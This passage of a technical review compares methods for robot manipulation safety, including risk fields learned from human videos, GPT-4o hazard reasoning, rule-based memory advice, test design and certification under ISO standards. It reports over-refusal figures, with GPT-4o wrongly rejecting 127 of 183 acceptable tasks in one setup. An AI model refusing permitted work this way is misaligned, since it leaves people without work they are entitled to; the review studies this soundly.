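The evidence about materials is much weaker. In another test, holding a hard object such as a cup above a laptop was unsafe, while holding a towel there was safe. NEUPRO got every case right, and Qwen3.5 got all the hard objects wrong. But NEUPRO used background knowledge about cups to classify them as hard, not the image. For the black-coated turner, NEUPRO would depend on what somebody had recorded about turners.

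### A language model's prior and people's distances

How close a robot may bring one object to another depends on both objects. People will carry a cereal box close to a laptop but keep a cup of water farther away. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns such distances from videos of people behaving safely. Unlike the latent safety filters described earlier, it needs no recordings of accidents.

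For a given pair of objects, they define the *viability* of being a distance d apart as

v(d) = P(distance < d | safe) × P(safe)

The first factor comes from seven videos, each up to two minutes long, in which a person moves one object around another. Software measures the distance between the objects, and a small network learns how close people bring them. The second factor is a prior, a judgement of the pair made before considering distance. The team had ChatGPT list 338 categories of household object and rate about 60,000 pairs from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe).

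For example, suppose the prior for a cup and a laptop is 0.25. In the videos, the cup was within 30 cm of the laptop 20% of the time and within 50 cm 60% of the time. Then v is 0.05 at 30 cm and 0.15 at 50 cm. With the cut-off of 0.1 that the team used on their robot, 30 cm is too close and 50 cm is acceptable. (They also soften the prior as distance grows, which doesn't change the outcome here.)

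Bayes' rule would also divide by how often the two objects are within d of each other, safely or not. Estimating that would require data from unsafe situations, so the team leave this frequency out and assume it doesn't depend on the objects. The result can rank risks, but it isn't a probability of harm, so a robot couldn't use it directly as p in the expected-cost rule.

In 16 robot experiments, 14 people rated how risky the arm's path looked. The new method's paths got the best rating 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 for a person steering the arm and 13 or 14 for each of two learned policies. The raters judged only risk, so they had no reason to mark down a needlessly wide detour, which makes the method's lead over the human less impressive.

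Several test objects, including a box cutter and an umbrella, were in ChatGPT's list but not in the videos. At least one, a drone, was in neither. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues don't score such objects separately, so the experiments don't show how much accuracy the method loses on them. For a scene object outside the 338 categories, the software uses the rating of the category that looks most similar.

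The list also has one entry each for "spatula" and "toaster", so a steel spatula and a plastic one get the same prior, even if they look different in the camera image.

Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, point out that this method also ignores barriers. A cup above a laptop is much less of a threat if a shelf is between them. Their method measures the shortest path through free space from the cup to the laptop. If the straight line is 20 cm and the way round the shelf is 50 cm, it multiplies the risk weight by 20/50, or 0.4, and reduces the risk further because the path is longer. They labelled the objects by hand in their simulated scenes, so those tests don't cover object recognition. A wire rack also wouldn't stop water, but it might count as solid on a coarse map.

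### Refusing the task or changing the path

A robot can keep coffee away from a laptop by taking a different path, but no path makes it safe to put a fork in a toaster. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) separate these two cases in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a picture of the scene, and first decides whether to reject the task. If it accepts, it names pairs of objects that could cause harm and chooses a relation to avoid from a written list: above, below, inside, between or collision.

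The remaining steps are geometric. Segmentation software finds the objects, and a depth camera locates them in space. To enforce "avoid above", the system extends the laptop's shape upwards into a pillar, smooths the pillar into a continuous field, and steers the held object around it.

In simulation, the robot completed 81.4% of tasks without entering a hazardous region when it used the new method, compared with 51.7% when it used plain obstacle avoidance. These averages include harmless scenes, which plain avoidance always handled safely. On the three tasks with a preventable hazard, the rates were about 66% and 3%. The new method also succeeded safely in nine of ten runs on a real arm.

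The system also rejected all 96 requests that it should have rejected, including the fork in the toaster and a metal cup in a microwave, and rejected none of the 183 that it should have accepted. The absence of wrong rejections is more informative, because a version that received only the instruction, with no picture, also rejected all 96. It could do so because an instruction like "put the fork on the toaster" already names both objects. HazardArena's judge also got most of its information from the words.

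The combination of picture and written structure prevented false rejections. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 127 of the 183 acceptable requests when it had the picture but answered in free text, and 54 when it had the structure but a text description in place of the picture.

In a preliminary comparison of seven VLMs, the structure lowered the share of missed hazards for three and raised it for four. Gemini ER 2 missed 13.2% when it answered freely and 41.5% when it had to choose from the list of five relations. Perhaps some hazards it would have described don't fit any of those relations, in which case the written list excludes hazards the model has learned to recognize.

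Sosa Guzmán and colleagues varied the positions of objects between runs but not the objects themselves, so they did not test unseen ones.

### Hazards that depend on the next action

A dusty plate on a counter is harmless until the robot intends to put food on it. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *negative affordance*, a hazard that exists only when the robot intends a particular action. The paper distinguishes it from lasting hazards, such as a running tap, which the robot must deal with before it finishes its task.

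The rules started as 20 general safety principles. GPT-4o translated these into a fixed vocabulary of tags, states and relations, and a person spent about an hour checking the result. One rule, which doesn't name specific objects such as plates or apples, applies when the robot is about to place anything tagged "food" on a dusty or stained container or surface.

While the robot works, a VLM maintains a graph of nearby objects with their tags and states. The planner outputs its next step, and the software checks for a rule that matches both the step and the graph. If one matches, the software adds advice to the planner's prompt, such as "wipe the plate first". The robot then continues the task instead of refusing it.

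People wrote the principles, but the system learns the advice from its own successes and failures. Early on, the advice was to close the fridge right after opening it, so the robot had to reopen it to get the peach. After some practice, the advice was to close the fridge after taking out the last item needed.

The tests used simulated household tasks with hidden hazards. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the planner, the share of tasks completed with every triggered hazard handled rose from 18.4% to 48.7%, and overall task success went up slightly. The researchers also varied what the planner received when a rule matched:

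| What the planner received | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|
| No memory system | 18.4% |
| The safety principle only | 28.1% |
| Recorded examples only | 21.3% |
| Learned advice and one example | 48.7% |

These results are the report's best evidence that rules and learned affordances work better together. The written rule identified the hazard in each of the last three versions, but the planner needed learned advice to respond to it usefully.

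The system should carry over to new objects, since its rules use tags instead of object names, but Sima and colleagues did not test this separately. The VLM assigns tags such as metal, glass, ceramic and plastic by appearance, so the coated turner would probably get the wrong tag.

### The missing comparison

| System | What people wrote | What came from data | Test on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
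| NEUPRO, Ye, Liu and colleagues | Rules and object properties | How to recognise relations in images | Yes, with high accuracy reported |
| Bayesian risk fields, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues | The formula and the cut-off | Ratings of object pairs, and safe distances | Some in the mix, with no separate score |
| 3D risk fields, Sosa Guzmán and colleagues | A list of relations and their geometry | Which pairs are hazardous | No |
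| Negative affordances, Sima and colleagues | Principles behind 20 rules | Tags, states and advice | Not separately |

None of these projects compares class-level rules with a learned affordance model on the same unseen objects, and no other published study appears to. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark of 75 simulated tasks for VLAs, has some of what such a comparison needs, including tasks that involve objects with unfamiliar shapes. But it tests safe grasping and unsafe instructions in separate groups of tasks, so it doesn't compare the two approaches on one set of hazards.

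A fair test would need look-alike pairs such as the two black turners, only one of which has steel inside. It would also need pairs that look different but share a hazard, such as a skewer and a crumpled ball of foil. A system that judges by appearance would tend to fail on both kinds of pair. An engineer should measure each object's conductivity beforehand, so that the correct answers don't come from people looking at photographs.

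Both methods should get the same sensors. Otherwise a rule with an inductive sensor would beat a learned model with only a camera, and the result would show only that the sensor was useful. A second round, in which both methods are given each object's true material, would show how many of the errors came from perception.

The scoring should count missed hazards and false alarms separately. Suppose 10 of 100 objects conduct electricity. One method misses five of them and raises no false alarms, while another catches all ten but wrongly flags five harmless objects. Both are 95% accurate, but the first would let the robot put five conductors in the toaster. Even a method that catches every hazard would have to be tested on at least 59 hazardous objects to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%.

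The choice of hazards could also decide which approach wins, since the rules have an advantage if every hazard comes from the rule-writer's list, and the learned model does if they all resemble its training data. It would be fairer for a third party to choose the hazards after both teams have frozen their systems. The evidence so far suggests that rules would do better on hazards common to objects of the same material, once the material is known, and that learned models would do better on arrangements like the caught cord.

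### What can a maker check before deployment?

Anyone who reads the toaster rule can see that it doesn't cover a plastic spoon melting on the wires. To find the same gap in a learned model, a tester has to think of trying a plastic spoon. Software can also check whether rules contradict each other, and engineers can prove that a barrier function keeps the arm behind a boundary.

But even a readable rule needs testing, just as a learned model does, to see whether the robot applies it to the right things. NEUPRO's explanations are readable, but a network produces the score behind "close", and training on whole rules could teach the network a slightly different meaning of "close" from the one people use. Ye, Liu and colleagues ran the right kind of test by checking eight predicates directly, but they used only five images for each.

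Makers also have to satisfy safety standards. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers industrial ones. Under such standards, a maker identifies the hazards, chooses safety functions, such as a protective stop, to control them, and shows how reliable those functions are. Engineers often express this reliability as a performance level, a scale defined in ISO 13849. Level d, for example, corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

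Showing that by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or four months with a thousand robots running day and night. For ordinary safety hardware, engineers can instead calculate the failure rate from the known rates of its parts. Nobody has such a rate for a VLM deciding whether a turner is plastic, and it would vary from one kitchen to the next. The calculation also deals mainly with parts that break, but a camera and a network can mislabel the coated turner while working as designed.

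The 96 correct rejections in Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' test fall far short of this. The trials repeated only three tasks, and even if they were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%. A speed limit near a marked boundary looks much easier to certify than the software that decides where to put the boundary.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the safety case for a general-purpose robot must rely heavily on evaluation, mostly offline because testing dangerous situations in the real world is unsafe. They want evaluation to continue after deployment and to weigh failures by severity. Continued testing is especially important for systems that change in use. Wu and colleagues' robot, for example, can add rules to its library and retrain the network that selects them, so a test before deployment covers only the original version.

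### Layers that share a camera

The usual argument for combining methods is that one layer can catch what another misses. A written rule may cover a hazard that the planner overlooks, and a filter may stop an unsafe movement that the planner proposes. Sinha and colleagues describe guardrails during operation as a final layer that complements safe design, but they warn that layers can cause new problems if they represent the scene differently or act at the wrong moment.

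The main objection is that many of these layers use the same perception. *LEASH* (2026) describes a robot with several safety gates that each review what it is about to do. Every gate receives the same 13 rules and the same current camera images. If a turner contains steel but looks plastic in those images, another gate is unlikely to detect the steel.

Suppose shared perception misses a fraction s of hazards, and each layer independently misses a fraction m of the rest. With k layers, the total share missed is

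s + (1 − s)mᵏ

If s is 5% and m is 10%, one layer misses 14.5% of hazards, two miss about 6%, and three miss about 5.1%. The second layer helps a lot, but the third adds little because adding layers can't bring the total below 5%.

Shared perception can also corrupt a system's checks on its own performance. In Sima and colleagues' design, the system uses the same graph to trigger the rules and later to confirm that the robot has dealt with the hazard. They acknowledge that errors in the graph make both steps less reliable. If the graph wrongly records a plate as clean after a wipe, the system will store that attempt as a success and may learn from it.

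Still, layers that share a camera can catch mistakes in reasoning. A second check of the same picture could well have stopped the model that pointed to the hot rope in ASIMOV-2.0. Such mistakes seem common, so these layers are worth having.

When a camera can't show what an object is made of, at least one layer has to get that information from another source. An inductive sensor in the gripper could detect metal and trigger the restriction near the toaster, whatever label the camera software had chosen. Some protection can come from the electrical supply instead of the robot. A circuit breaker cuts the power if a skewer short-circuits the heating wires, and a residual-current device cuts it if current leaks to earth through a person, but neither will stop the plastic spoon from melting.
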